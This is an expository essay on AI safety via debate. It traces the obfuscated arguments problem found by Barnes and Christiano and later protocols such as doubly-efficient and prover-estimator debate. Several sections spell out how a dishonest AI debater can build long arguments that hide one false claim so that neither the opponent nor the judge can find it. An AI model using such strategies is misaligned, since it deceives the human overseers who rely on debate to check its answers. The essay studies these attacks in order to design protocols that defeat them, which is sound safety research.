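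The debate also needs a rule for choosing which dispute to pursue. If a randomly picked debater chooses, the liar can raise the same question at every opportunity, and the debate may never reach anything the judge can settle. Barnes and Christiano introduced recursion payments, under which a debater gives up a little of its score in order to choose. If neither debater is willing to do so, the debate ends, and if both are, one is picked at random. Barnes explained the idea in a 2021 interview on Filan's podcast AXRP. The rule depends on the honest debater knowing where the mistake is. That debater can give up score a few times, reach the mistake and win the score back, while a liar attacking an argument without mistakes keeps losing score.

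Claims about probabilities had to be scored differently. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the liar says 99.99%. If the debater who gave the higher probability to the actual outcome wins, the liar wins 98 times out of 100. Barnes and Christiano instead use a proper scoring rule, which gives debaters their best expected score when they state the probability they believe. For example, each debater could receive the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. With natural logarithms, the liar gains about 0.02 points on the honest debater in each of the 98 cases but loses about 5.3 in each of the other two. Over a hundred debates, the honest debater finishes about 8.6 points ahead. Training then has to reward the average score instead of the number of wins.

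Debaters could also give answers that depended on earlier ones. If the liar relies on claims A and B, and the honest debater knows that exactly one is false but not which, the honest debater can say that A has a 50% chance of being true and that B is false if A is true. This lets the honest debater express what they know, but it doesn't help anyone find the false claim.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

Cross-examination also changed the theory. In the halving proof for PSPACE, Alice writes down the contents of a computer's memory halfway through a run. She can do this only if the memory is small enough for the judge to read. If it is exponentially large, she has to describe it vaguely, and her description may seem to fit both halves even though no exact memory state fits both. The iceberg argument worked the same way.

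Barnes and colleagues let Bob ask a copy of Alice, saved at the start of the debate, for any single bit of the memory at any step. The copy doesn't know how the debate has gone, so its answers amount to one fixed record of the whole run, although nobody writes it down. If Alice's final answer is wrong, the record must contain a wrong step. Bob narrows the dispute to that step, and the judge checks the few bits involved. If Alice disagrees with the copy about one of them, Bob can show that she has contradicted herself.

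According to Barnes and colleagues, this extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems where a yes answer has a proof that may be exponentially long and that a computer can check in exponential time. One example is a sudoku with far too many cells to print, where a short program generates the clues. Alice claims to have a solution but never writes it out. Bob asks her copies about two cells in the same row, and they answer 7 for both, which shows that the solution is invalid.

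Bob has to know which of exponentially many cells to ask about. Barnes and colleagues assume that he knows what Alice will answer because both debaters are copies of one system. Barnes told Filan that the two would also share activations, the internal signals of the neural network. Even so, Bob needs unlimited computing power to search the record.

The debate game may not have an equilibrium. Barnes and colleagues compare it to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of each other and teammates lose if they choose different moves. If teammates use some method to agree on a move, their opponents can work out the move and beat it. If they choose at random, they often won't match. The 2018 paper expressed the hope that debaters would be honest in every equilibrium, but that wouldn't help if no equilibrium exists.

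In Lakatos's terms, cross-examination is still the best candidate for a progressive revision in this period, because it was meant to stop ambiguity but also enlarged the class of problems that debate could settle in theory. This gain was probably not a complete surprise, since Barnes told Filan that the idea came from Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. The evidence that cross-examination helped in practice was a handful of examples that looked promising.

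### When neither debater can find the mistake

The prime debate works because Bob can count the primes in any range. Barnes and colleagues consider a similar counting debate in which both debaters know the total for the full range but can count exactly only in short ranges and have to estimate the rest. Suppose Alice claims a total that is eight too high. She splits it between two halves so that both numbers look reasonable. Bob knows that the total is wrong, but his estimates are too rough for him to know which half to dispute, so he guesses. On average, each guess halves the error in the range under dispute. After ten guesses, the expected error is less than 0.01, so when the judge checks Alice's claim about that range, it is probably correct and Bob loses.

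Barnes had run into a case like this while playing both sides of a debate about water squirting out of two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, the water must squirt equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest debater could use Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the faulty step. She could have relied on the perpetual motion argument, but then the judge would have had to weigh one complete argument against another, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

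By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano called these "obfuscated arguments" and had a general method for building them. It is easiest to follow in formal logic, where "X ⇒ Y" means "if X, then Y" and is false only when X is true and Y is false. Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks some unrelated statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, and makes two claims:

1. A
2. A ⇒ F

If both were true, F would be true. Since F is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on whether A is true. Alice then picks two more statements with even chances, B and C. She defends claim 1 with "B ⇒ A" and "(B ⇒ A) ⇒ A", and claim 2 with "C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)" and "(C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)". In each pair, the two new claims together imply the claim they support. There are four possibilities, each with a probability of one in four:

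| Is A true? | The other statement | The only false claim |
|---|---|---|
| No | B is true | B ⇒ A |
| No | B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |
| Yes | C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| Yes | C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |

Alice can keep splitting claims this way. A true claim gives her two true ones, and a false claim gives her one true and one false. After twenty levels, she has 2^20 = 1,048,576 claims, and only one is false. If Bob doesn't know which claims are true, he has to guess at every level, and he will reach the false one about once in a million debates. Alice doesn't know where it is either, which helps her, because Bob is a copy of the same system and would know about any mistake she could find.

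Alice looks for a sub-claim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. The sub-claim should support her answer and sound like something an honest debater would say. After repeating this many times, she is either defending something true or has collected enough false premises to argue for almost anything.

### The factors of RSA-2048

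Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a 2,048-bit number, the product of two large primes that are extremely hard to find. A primality test, which is a much easier calculation, can show that the number is not prime. Suppose the honest debater says that it has prime factors and gives the test result, along with a proof that the test is reliable. The liar says that it has none, and splits this into two claims, that there is no prime factor below some number X and that there is none above it.

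At least one half of the liar's case is wrong. If the honest debater could always tell which, they could use this to find the factors. Without that ability, they can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the liar can say the same about the proof that the test is reliable.

Barnes and Christiano do not think this particular example would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that mistakes in a proof about primality tests are much easier to find than the factors of an enormous number. If an opponent searches the proof and finds no mistake, this suggests that there is none. Failing to find a mistake in the liar's argument suggests very little, because nobody would expect to find it even if it existed. One reader asked why the judge couldn't check the whole honest proof, and Barnes later told Filan that the proof would not be very long.

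The physics arguments worried the researchers more. They wrote false arguments about the iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string, and at the early branches they could not tell which half contained the mistake. For comparison, they also began writing honest arguments in the same form. These already had about thirty claims each when less than half written, and the biggest disagreement about a final claim was between 96% and almost 100% confidence. To side with the honest debater, a judge would often need to be at least 99% sure of something, which is hard for a person who doesn't know physics.

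### What the judge sees

A judge facing an obfuscated argument sees a long chain of reasonable claims. One debater says there is probably no mistake in it, and the other says there probably is one but can't point to it. The judge sees the same thing when the long argument is honest and the debater who complains about a hidden mistake is lying. If the judge checks a thousand of Alice's million claims, the chance of finding the false one is about 0.1%, so the check will almost always give the same result in both cases.

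If the judge accepts every argument in which nobody can point to a mistake, liars will use obfuscated arguments, but if the judge rejects an argument whenever the opponent insists that it contains a mistake somewhere, liars can defeat any long honest argument. The judge could avoid this dilemma if there were a way to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones. Obfuscated arguments are long and a single mistake ruins them, but the same is true of many honest arguments. Obfuscated arguments also aren't the reason anyone believes their conclusions, but this can be true of honest arguments too. An expert may know an answer through intuition built up over years, and then has to construct a longer argument to convince a layperson.

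Barnes and Christiano expect the obfuscated arguments problem to affect AI systems because a system may have learned from its training data how to answer a question quickly, without being able to find a mistake in an argument made of steps that people understand. They had earlier hoped that two debaters could explore a small part of an argument too large for anyone to write out, and so establish its truth, but they now thought this hope was "overly optimistic".

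Barnes and Christiano describe the loss as a fall from the complexity class PSPACE to MA (Merlin–Arthur). In MA, Merlin has unlimited computing power but may lie. He sends Arthur one proof of polynomial length, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time, using random choices and with a small chance of error. MA is therefore NP with a checker that can use randomness, and many complexity theorists suspect the two classes are equal. Barnes and Christiano say that if the debaters are limited to polynomial-time computation, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA. Such debaters cannot search an exponentially large argument for its one mistake. If an argument is short enough to search, no elaborate game is needed, because the debaters can write it out and a model trained to imitate human checkers can check every step.

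In theory, that would be a large loss. The 2018 argument started from NP, and adding a second debater was supposed to let the judge decide much harder problems. In practice, debate could still help with arguments that are too long for a person to check unaided but short compared with the computation used in training.

Barnes and Christiano also make an exception for arguments that still hold when a few of their claims are false. Suppose a conclusion depends on a million claims but is wrong only if at least 1% of them are false. If the conclusion is wrong, 500 random checks would find a false claim more than 99% of the time. One of the later protocols builds on this exception. However, Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions rest on arguments that are neither short nor robust enough.

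Iterated amplification, a method closely related to debate, has the same difficulty. It trains a system to answer hard questions by splitting them into easier ones, but the system may be unable to answer some of the resulting parts. For knowledge that comes from experience rather than step-by-step reasoning, Barnes and Christiano suggested looking for ways to check directly what a model has learned from its data, instead of making it argue for each answer.

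### Who had seen it coming

Barnes and Christiano say that Irving and others had pointed out several years earlier that debate may fail if the best moves are too hard to compute. In their view, the new finding was that people can often construct such situations in ordinary language, in a way that is hard to tell from honest play. They link to a document as evidence of the earlier discussion, but a reader who followed the link found it was private.

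Judging by the public record, the 2018 paper anticipated only some of the problems found in the human debates. Its section 5.3 raises the concern that arguments may be too much for the judge, which fits the iceberg debates fairly well. In an obfuscated argument, however, the judge may understand every claim, but the debaters can't find the mistake.

Section 5.5 of the 2018 paper comes closer. It expresses the hope that imperfect debaters would overlook arguments but not deliberately mislead the judge. Irving and Askell repeated a version of this hope in 2019, writing that misleading the judge should still be a losing strategy if the two sides are reasonably well matched. In the example of Alice's million claims, she and Bob are equally capable, but she wins by misleading the judge. The 2018 paper therefore left the general problem open, and the finding, if it holds, contradicts what Irving,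 its lead author, hoped.

Barnes and colleagues made a better prediction in early 2020. They called the difficulty the "long computation problem" and warned of "a promising dishonest strategy" that would exploit the debaters' limits. This warning predicted the findings of December 2020, but the prediction was not very risky, since Barnes had already failed to refute her own argument about the pipes.

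No new rule dealt with the obfuscated arguments problem, so Barnes and Christiano narrowed their claim. They had said that debate could settle questions with human-understandable arguments of any size, and now said that the arguments must be short or robust. Lakatos recommended this kind of accommodation for theorems. They made the concession openly, and the narrower claim shows later researchers what to work on. But it is hard to know in advance whether the answer to a question about economic policy, for example, has such an argument behind it.

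### Is it only physics?

Readers of Barnes and Christiano's post suggested several solutions. One proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments before the debate, so that each can quote unsupported statements from the other's. The reply was that this works only for arguments short enough to write out, which again limits debate to MA rather than PSPACE.

Another reader thought the honest debater should start a debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. The reply called this the obvious next step but doubted it would work. For example, an experienced physicist may feel that an approach is needlessly messy but struggle to prove this to someone who hasn't solved hundreds of similar problems. Shah (2021), in *Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate*, an issue of his Alignment Newsletter, wasn't sure the problem would matter in practice. He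 thought general techniques for making AI systems robust might take care of it, but didn't say which.

The second reader was also surprised that an expert could so easily write a false argument that an equally good expert couldn't refute, and wondered whether this was specific to physics. The reader asked whether anyone had shown the arguments to other experts, and the reply was "Not systematically." The reply added that the argument only has to look normal to the judge, since an expert's suspicion doesn't help unless the expert can explain it.

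Barnes told Filan that her team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that liars can construct obfuscated arguments. They had written some themselves, looked them over and concluded that a person with practice could probably get good at it. She didn't think this should necessarily convince other people, though she was pessimistic herself.

The choice of questions also makes the results hard to generalise. Barnes and colleagues were looking for "the easiest thing that should work but doesn't". They preferred puzzles without a simple, decisive argument for the right answer, and avoided those that needed much formal mathematics, where they were fairly confident that debate would work. Searching for questions on which debate fails is a sensible way to find faults in a protocol, but it cannot show how common those faults are.

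The problem might be worse in other subjects. Barnes said that in a debate about mechanics, she might notice that something looked fishy, because arguments about energy are usually simpler than arguments about forces, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like.

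## Doubly-efficient debate, the first revision of the theory

An obfuscated argument wins because it is too large for the honest debater to find its one mistake. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, Google DeepMind, 2023) sets out rules under which the honest debater never has to search for such a mistake. The 2018 paper limited only the judge's computing time. The new rules also limit how much the honest debater has to compute, which is why the debate is called "doubly efficient". The liar may still have unlimited computing power.

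### Human judgement as an oracle

Brown-Cohen and colleagues have in mind tasks such as drafting a contract or a law, where misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions. In the blog post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen and Irving mention Robert Moses, an unelected New York official who drafted state laws in which a few key phrases gave him far more power than the legislators who passed them realised. Expert lawyers would have to check all of a law drafted by an AI system before anyone could trust it, and training would need such a check for every example.

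The theory represents human judgement as an oracle. In complexity theory, an oracle answers a yes-or-no question in one step without showing how it got the answer. A program M, which can be a list of instructions in ordinary language, consults the oracle whenever it needs a judgement, such as whether a clause is acceptable. The correct answer to the whole question is whatever M would output if people answered all its queries. Irving later described this assumption as having two parts, that running M in full would give a safe answer and that doing so would take too many resources.

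The debaters and the judge can all query the oracle, but only the judge's queries take human time, because a real person answers them. A debater instead uses what it learned in training to predict what a person would say.

The black box is also why there are two debaters. Complexity theorists have known since the early 1990s how a single untrusted prover can convince a weak judge of anything in PSPACE. But that method needs the code of the computation, and nobody has the code for human judgement. The single-prover theorem is false when the computation can consult a black box, but the version with two competing provers still holds.

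Three numbers describe a protocol: the honest debater's computing time, the judge's computing time and the number of queries the judge makes. The protocol must also be complete and sound. Completeness means that if Alice's claim is true and she plays honestly, the judge accepts it with probability at least c, whatever Bob does. Soundness means that if her claim is false and Bob plays honestly, the judge accepts it with probability at most s, whatever Alice does. Here c is above one half and s is below it. In a doubly-efficient protocol, the honest debater needs only polynomial time, and ideally the judge makes the same number of queries however long the computation is.

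### One wrong line

Suppose the question is whether at least two of three studies on caffeine and learning are free of obvious flaws, a cut-down version of an example in the paper. People would say that the first study is sound and the other two are flawed, so the answer is no. Alice claims that it is yes, and the rules make her write out every step:

| Line | Step | What Alice writes |
|---|---|---|
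| 1 | Is study 1 sound? | Yes |
| 2 | Sound studies so far | 1 |
| 3 | Is study 2 sound? | No |
| 4 | Sound studies so far | 1 |
| 5 | Is study 3 sound? | Yes |
| 6 | Sound studies so far | 2 |
| 7 | Are there at least two? | Yes |

Bob works through the same steps and points to line 5. The judge ignores the other lines, asks a person whether study 3 is sound, hears that it isn't and declares Bob the winner. Alice could instead have told the truth on line 5 and still written 2 on line 6. Bob would then point to line 6, and the judge could see without asking anyone that the count should have stayed at 1, given lines 4 and 5.

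If every line follows correctly from the lines it depends on, the last line is the right answer. So if Alice gives a false answer, at least one of her lines must be wrong, however much computing power she has. If she is honest, every line will pass the check, whichever one Bob picks.

With a million studies, the judge would still check one line and make at most one query. Alice and Bob would each have to run the whole program once. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the work of running a program of T steps at T log T, where the logarithm accounts for the extra work of keeping track of the position in the computation.

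They would also keep using the debate after training, which the 2018 design did not require. No human judges would take part, and users would trust Alice's output as long as Bob didn't object.

### When people disagree

People judging whether a study has a clear flaw will probably disagree. In the stochastic version of the protocol, the oracle therefore returns yes with some probability, independently each time, so M's output also depends on chance. Alice claims that M would output yes at least two-thirds of the time, and the theorem covers questions where the true probability is either at least two-thirds or below one-third.

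For each line, Alice now states the probability of a yes. To settle the line by chance, one copy of each debater picks a random number between 0 and 1, and the copies cannot communicate. The protocol adds the two numbers and keeps only the fractional part. If the result is no greater than Alice's probability, the line reads yes. For example, if Alice says 0.7 and the numbers are 0.83 and 0.42, the sum is 1.25, which leaves 0.25, so the line reads yes. As long as one of the two numbers is truly random, the result is too, whatever the other debater does.

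Bob can stop the debate at any line and dispute the probability Alice gives there. Suppose Alice says that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in a study. The judge asks many people, and Alice wins if the share who find one is close enough to three-quarters. If Bob never objects, the last line decides the debate.

Because the judge can only check whether a probability is roughly right, small errors in many lines could add up to a wrong answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require M to be smooth, or K-Lipschitz. This means that if the probabilities of the human judgements change slightly, M's output changes by less than K times as much:

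change in M's chance of a yes < K × largest change in the probability of any judgement

Every program of T steps meets this condition for some K about as large as T, but the protocol saves human time only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T. The judge has to measure a probability to within a fraction of 1/K, which takes a number of queries proportional to K², whereas asking people about everything would take at most about T queries.

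Laws and contracts can fail this test. Suppose M approves a law only if people accept all thousand of its clauses. If the chance of accepting each clause falls from 100% to 99.9%, the chance of accepting all of them falls from 100% to 37%. K is then at least 1,000, so K² is at least a million, while asking about each clause once would take only a thousand queries.

Asking several people about each clause and going by the majority would help. If 95% of people accept a clause, the majority of a hundred will almost certainly accept it, and the same is true at 94%. This makes the program longer, but the debaters do the extra work. A majority vote doesn't help with clauses on which people are evenly split, and some of those may matter most.

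A "constant" number of queries can also be very large. With the constants in the published proof, a program with K = 1 needs about 20 million queries to settle one disputed line. These constants are probably far from the best possible, but the theorem describes how the required resources grow and is little help in estimating how many queries a real experiment would need. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also verified a version of the proof in Lean, a proof checker. That version has different constants and takes its random numbers from an outside source, so it does not cover the step in which the debaters produce them.

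### A hundred heads, again

The 2018 paper had left open how to debate a simulation that involves chance. For example, Alice might claim that a hundred tosses of a fair coin all came up heads. Under the new rules, she gives the probability of heads for each toss, and the shared random number decides the outcome. If she says 50%, her chance of getting a hundred heads is 1 in 2^100. If she says 100%, Bob stops the debate and the judge samples the coin. With K = 1, she can misstate each probability by a fraction of a percentage point before Bob objects, but the smoothness condition limits how much she can gain.

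Irving and colleagues had doubted that systems could learn a game that fixes all the random numbers in advance. The 2023 protocol fixes them one line at a time, so nobody has to predict how a long list of them will affect the result. But the debaters must play every step in turn, and the original problem concerned simulations with exponentially many steps, which they could never finish. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have therefore resolved the doubt only for simulations short enough to run in full.

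### When Alice has to find the argument

So far, both debaters know the program in advance. In the remaining theorems, Alice also has to supply a witness, a proposed solution or proof that M checks. For example, a researcher might just ask whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice's witness would be a plan for reviewing the studies, with a justification for each step, and M would check the justifications and carry out the plan. Bob can object to any line of either part.

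The main results follow, with constant factors omitted. T is the number of steps, S is the amount of memory M uses, and l is the length of a query.

| Setting | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Judge's queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed judgements, halving protocol | T log T | S log T | constant |
| Fixed judgements, full transcript | T log T | l log T | constant |
| Variable judgements, full transcript | K² T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

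Adding a witness doesn't change the resources that the two transcript protocols need. The theorem for fixed judgements with a witness gives the debater's time as T, but its proof gives T log T. With variable judgements, the honest side is guaranteed only a three-in-five chance of winning a debate, but repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict can make errors as rare as desired.

The computation counted for the protocol does not include finding the witness. If a claim is true but Alice can't find a witness for it, she loses. Bob can defeat a false claim by checking the witness Alice gives, without finding one himself. The difficulty of finding a witness can therefore make the protocol reject true claims, but not accept false ones.

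### Everything has to be written down

The rules defeat the obfuscated argument that RSA-2048 has no prime factors. The liar can no longer make claims about whole ranges of numbers, because a person cannot judge such claims directly. Instead, the liar would have to write out a check of up to 2^1024 possible factors. The honest debater can write out a primality test.

But the honest debater also has to write everything out. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "significant sacrifice". Its example is an AI programmer, who would have to document every piece of code so completely that the documentation answered any objection a reviewer might raise. In the 2018 game, the programmer could wait for an objection and explain only the part in dispute.

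*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* accepts that people could in principle carry out any AI system's computation in steps they understand, and that, on a standard assumption in complexity theory, the human version would be only polynomially longer. That can still be far too long. If the number of steps is squared, an argument of ten thousand steps becomes one of a hundred million. The post also considers a system that has learned quick rules of thumb from its training data, where the only justification people could check would be about as long as the data. An expert physicist who can tell that an argument is wrong but cannot say why is in a similar position.

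The obvious remedy is to let debaters make large claims again and expand only the disputed ones, but this brings back the obfuscated arguments problem, which the next revision of the theory was meant to solve.

### Can the debaters and the judge do their part?

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two systems with equal abilities, one of them truthful. The objection about equal abilities applies less to the 2023 protocol, because its theorems hold even if the liar is much stronger, as long as the honest debater can run M. The objection about truthfulness is more serious, because the theorems show that an honest strategy wins but not that training will find it.

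Chen and colleagues propose using a single prover instead. If M's output would stay the same with a small fraction of the human judgements wrong, the judge needs to check only a sample of them. Chen and colleagues also cite a proof that no such single-prover method works for every computation that uses an oracle. If the answer depends on every judgement being right, the judge would have to check them all. Bob spares the judge this work by pointing to the wrong judgement, so a second debater is most valuable for arguments that a single mistake would ruin. But when judgements vary, these arguments tend to fail the smoothness condition.

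Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that debaters can predict human judgements very accurately, and they acknowledge that this may overstate the power of AI systems. They also ask whether their results could hold with an oracle that is wrong about some questions. In the current theory, an error that most people share becomes part of the correct answer. If people overlook a certain kind of flaw in medical studies, M will overlook it too, and an honest Bob has no grounds for objecting. The 2018 paper raised the concern that judges might be too biased for debate to work. The 2023 theorems set this concern aside by defining the correct answer as the one people would reach if they judged every step.

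### A retreat or a better theorem?

The 2018 theorem had an easily missed assumption, that the honest debater can find the winning moves. Obfuscated arguments exposed it, much as the picture frame exposed the stretching assumption in Lakatos's story about polyhedra. Brown-Cohen and colleagues followed Lakatos's advice and wrote the assumption into the theorem, where it appears as the honest debater's computing time. A defender could instead have kept the theorem unchanged by saying that obfuscated arguments are not proper debates.

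The 2018 theorem still holds. When the halving protocol runs on a problem that needs a modest amount of memory but exponential time, the judge's work is still polynomial, and the new theorem adds that the honest debater's work is exponential. The new theorem is therefore stronger on paper, but it supports a narrower claim about practical use, because a real debater can play only if the whole argument has a manageable length.

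Barnes and Christiano had already described this limit in 2020, concluding that debaters with limited computing power can establish only claims in MA. The 2023 theorems with a witness cover the same class and its simpler relative NP, with human judgement added as an oracle. Barnes and Christiano had also thought that arguments this short needed no debate, only a model trained to imitate human checkers. The 2023 protocol improves on that by sending the disputed step to a real person. But the debaters also rely on learned predictions of human judgement, and if both make the same mistake, neither disputes the step.

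The protocol is therefore an accommodation of the obfuscated arguments problem, though a useful one. People can only partly tell whether a real question meets the new conditions. They can see whether Alice has written out a complete argument, but K is harder to work out for a contract, and the debate would not reveal whether careful people would reach the wrong answer. The paper reports no experiments, so it had not yet confirmed any new fact, which Lakatos would have required for the revision to count as progressive.

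The next assumption to be dropped may be the oracle, which treats human judgement as a black box. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) consider problems that debaters split into smaller and smaller parts. They prove that no protocol that treats human judgement this way can do substantially better than theirs. Further progress would require assumptions about how people judge, which psychologists could test.

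## Prover-estimator debate and the stability condition

Doubly-efficient debate protects Bob from obfuscated arguments by making Alice write out every step. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen and colleagues return to the recursive form of debate from 2018, in which Alice makes large claims and explains only the one under discussion. To stop her from hiding a mistake, they have Bob estimate how likely each part of her argument is to be true, instead of requiring him to say where the mistake is.

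### Odds instead of objections

Alice is now called the prover and Bob the estimator. A debate goes like this:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
3. She splits her claim into sub-claims, with an agreed rule for how their answers settle the claim.
4. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims.
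5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and steps 2 to 5 repeat with it.
6. After a fixed number of splits, a person judges the last sub-claim.

In earlier protocols Bob chose which part to pursue. Here Alice chooses, because she has to show that Bob's numbers are wrong.

Alice can gain points in two ways. After each split, a program draws a yes or no for every sub-claim according to Bob's probabilities and works out what those answers imply for the claim that was split. If Bob gave that claim a 20% chance but his probabilities for the sub-claims make it true far more often, Alice gains points, provided she said that 20% was too low. When claims are no longer split, a person's verdict replaces the random draw. Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and the stakes rise with every split.

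Suppose the claim is that a statistical assumption is sound. Both sides agree that it holds if more than half of twelve papers are correct and support it, and eight of them meet both conditions. With only one split, suitable stakes are 1/16 for the opening, 1/4 for consistency and 1 for the person's verdict. Alice wins the opening stake if a random draw using Bob's first probability matches her answer.

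| What happens | Opening | Consistency | Person's verdict | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice is right and Bob is honest | 1/16 | 0 | 0 | 1/16 |
| Alice is right; Bob denies the claim but accepts the eight papers | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Alice is right; Bob denies the claim and says two of the eight papers are bad | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Alice is wrong; two of her eight papers are bad, but nobody knows which | 0 | 0 | 0 on average | 0 on average |

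In both of the last two rows, Bob says that two of the eight papers are bad but he doesn't know which, so each has a 75% chance of being good. If Alice knows that all eight are good, she can pick any of them, say that 75% is too low and collect a quarter of a point. If two are bad and she can't tell which, 75% is right on average, so she can't expect to gain by challenging it. Alice benefited from not knowing where her own mistake was in an obfuscated argument, but under these rules it stops her from scoring.

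### How good Bob has to be

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob whose probabilities she cannot tell from the truth, on average over many questions. This Bob needs only moderately more computing power than Alice does.

The proof builds this Bob by starting with even odds on everything. Whenever Alice has a test that can tell his numbers from the true answers, the proof shifts his numbers in the direction given by her test. A standard result about online gradient descent, the method of step-by-step correction used here, shows that she runs out of tests after a limited number of shifts. But nobody can run the procedure, because each step requires the true answers, so the theorem shows that a good Bob exists and training has to find him.

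The estimator may also require a lot of computation. Its size grows in proportion to 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims in each split. With ten sub-claims, that factor is about a billion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat q as a small constant, which keeps the theorem correct but rules out splitting a claim into 99 sub-claims, one per paper.

Bob's construction also uses Alice's strategy, so he has to know roughly what she knows. This assumption is reasonable if both are copies of one model, but a much stronger Alice might see a flaw in his estimates that he could not have anticipated.

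With such a Bob, lying does not pay. If the debate has d splits and the stakes grow by a factor of ρ each time, Alice's average score satisfies

average score ≤ (share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + a small error

An honest Alice can guarantee herself a payoff of 1/ρ^(d+1) on every question where her argument meets the conditions, so she loses about that much with each wrong answer.

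This describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then chooses the best reply. Alice has to lead because the proof fits Bob's numbers to a particular Alice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that in every such equilibrium, even an approximate one, Alice answers nearly all questions correctly, as long as she can answer the sub-claims herself and her arguments are stable. They recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice during training, so that she always faces something close to his best reply.

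They also point out that Alice's average score shows whether training has worked, since she cannot reach the honest level unless she is usually right. This would be a valuable warning sign, because the method is meant for questions nobody can check. But it depends on Bob playing close to his best reply, because a dishonest Alice could also score well against a badly trained Bob.

### The same doubts about an honest argument

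The last two rows of the table also show how the protocol can fail. Suppose Alice has written a program of a hundred functions, all of which must work, and all of them do. Bob says that exactly one is broken but that he has no idea which, so he gives each function a 99% chance of working. These estimates are consistent with his claim that the program fails. Alice knows that he is wrong, but his estimate for each function is off by only one percentage point. With the stakes from the table, lying loses Bob 1/100 of a point at the end and saves him 1/16 at the beginning, so he does better by lying.

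Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule out such arguments with the stability condition. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever Bob's probability for each sub-claim is close to the truth, the probability those numbers imply for the main claim is close to it too:

error in the main claim ≤ ρ × largest error in any sub-claim

For the twelve papers, ρ is 4, because Bob has to be wrong by at least 25 percentage points on some paper to deny the claim completely. For the hundred functions, ρ is 100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues could make the stakes grow by a factor of 100 per split, but after five splits the reward for an honest answer would be one part in a trillion, which would probably be too small to affect training.

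The 2025 version measured Bob's errors using his probability for each sub-claim given the answers already drawn for earlier ones. In a footnote to their July 2026 revision, Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the main theorem wrong, and they now use the probability of each sub-claim on its own. The 2025 version also contained a theorem that enough independent evidence for each claim would make an argument stable. This suggested a way to fix a fragile argument, although the protocol could not check whether the evidence was independent.

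That theorem is not in the revised version, and the program would still fail the corrected condition even with extra evidence. Suppose ten separate tests support each function. Bob can say that one function is broken and that all ten of its tests are misleading. Each test then has a 1% chance of being wrong, just as each function did before.

### Sampling a sub-claim

In October 2026, Li and colleagues, including Brown-Cohen, published a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and answers each one, and these answers must together imply her original answer. If Bob shows that a small error in her sub-claims could overturn the conclusion, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random and the debate continues with it, until a person judges the last one.

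Li and colleagues use a majority vote over published papers as their example. Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of them support her claim. If the claim is false, at most half do, so at least a sixth of all the papers must be ones she has lied about. Bob samples from the two-thirds she counted as support, and his chance of finding a lie is at least

(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4

Now suppose Alice says that 50 papers out of 99 support her. One bad paper would overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rules, he objects that the argument is too sensitive instead of checking any papers, and Alice loses even if all 50 are good.

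To extend this beyond majority votes, Li and colleagues use fractional block sensitivity, a measure from the branch of complexity theory that studies how much of its input a program must read. A set of sub-claims is a sensitive block if changing all of their answers would change the conclusion. Bob gives each sub-claim a nonnegative weight so that every sensitive block has a total weight of at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity, ρ, is the smallest total weight across all sub-claims that achieves this. Bob samples each sub-claim in proportion to its weight.

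If Alice's claim is false, the sub-claims she has lied about form a sensitive block, because correcting them would change the conclusion. That block weighs at least 1 out of a total of ρ, so Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a lie. If Alice counts eight of twelve papers as support, every sensitive block contains at least two of those eight, so a weight of 1/2 on each is enough and ρ is 4. If all of a hundred functions must work, each one is a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 100. The revised prover-estimator paper proves that these are the same numbers as in the stability condition.

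The savings grow with depth. If every claim rests on 99 sub-claims, an argument five levels deep has 99^5 claims at the bottom, or about 9.5 billion. If ρ is 4, Bob has at least a 1 in 4^5 (1 in 1,024) chance of following a lie to the bottom, so about 4,700 debates would catch a liar 99% of the time. An honest Alice with a stable argument never loses a debate, so a single loss means that she lied or that her argument was unstable.

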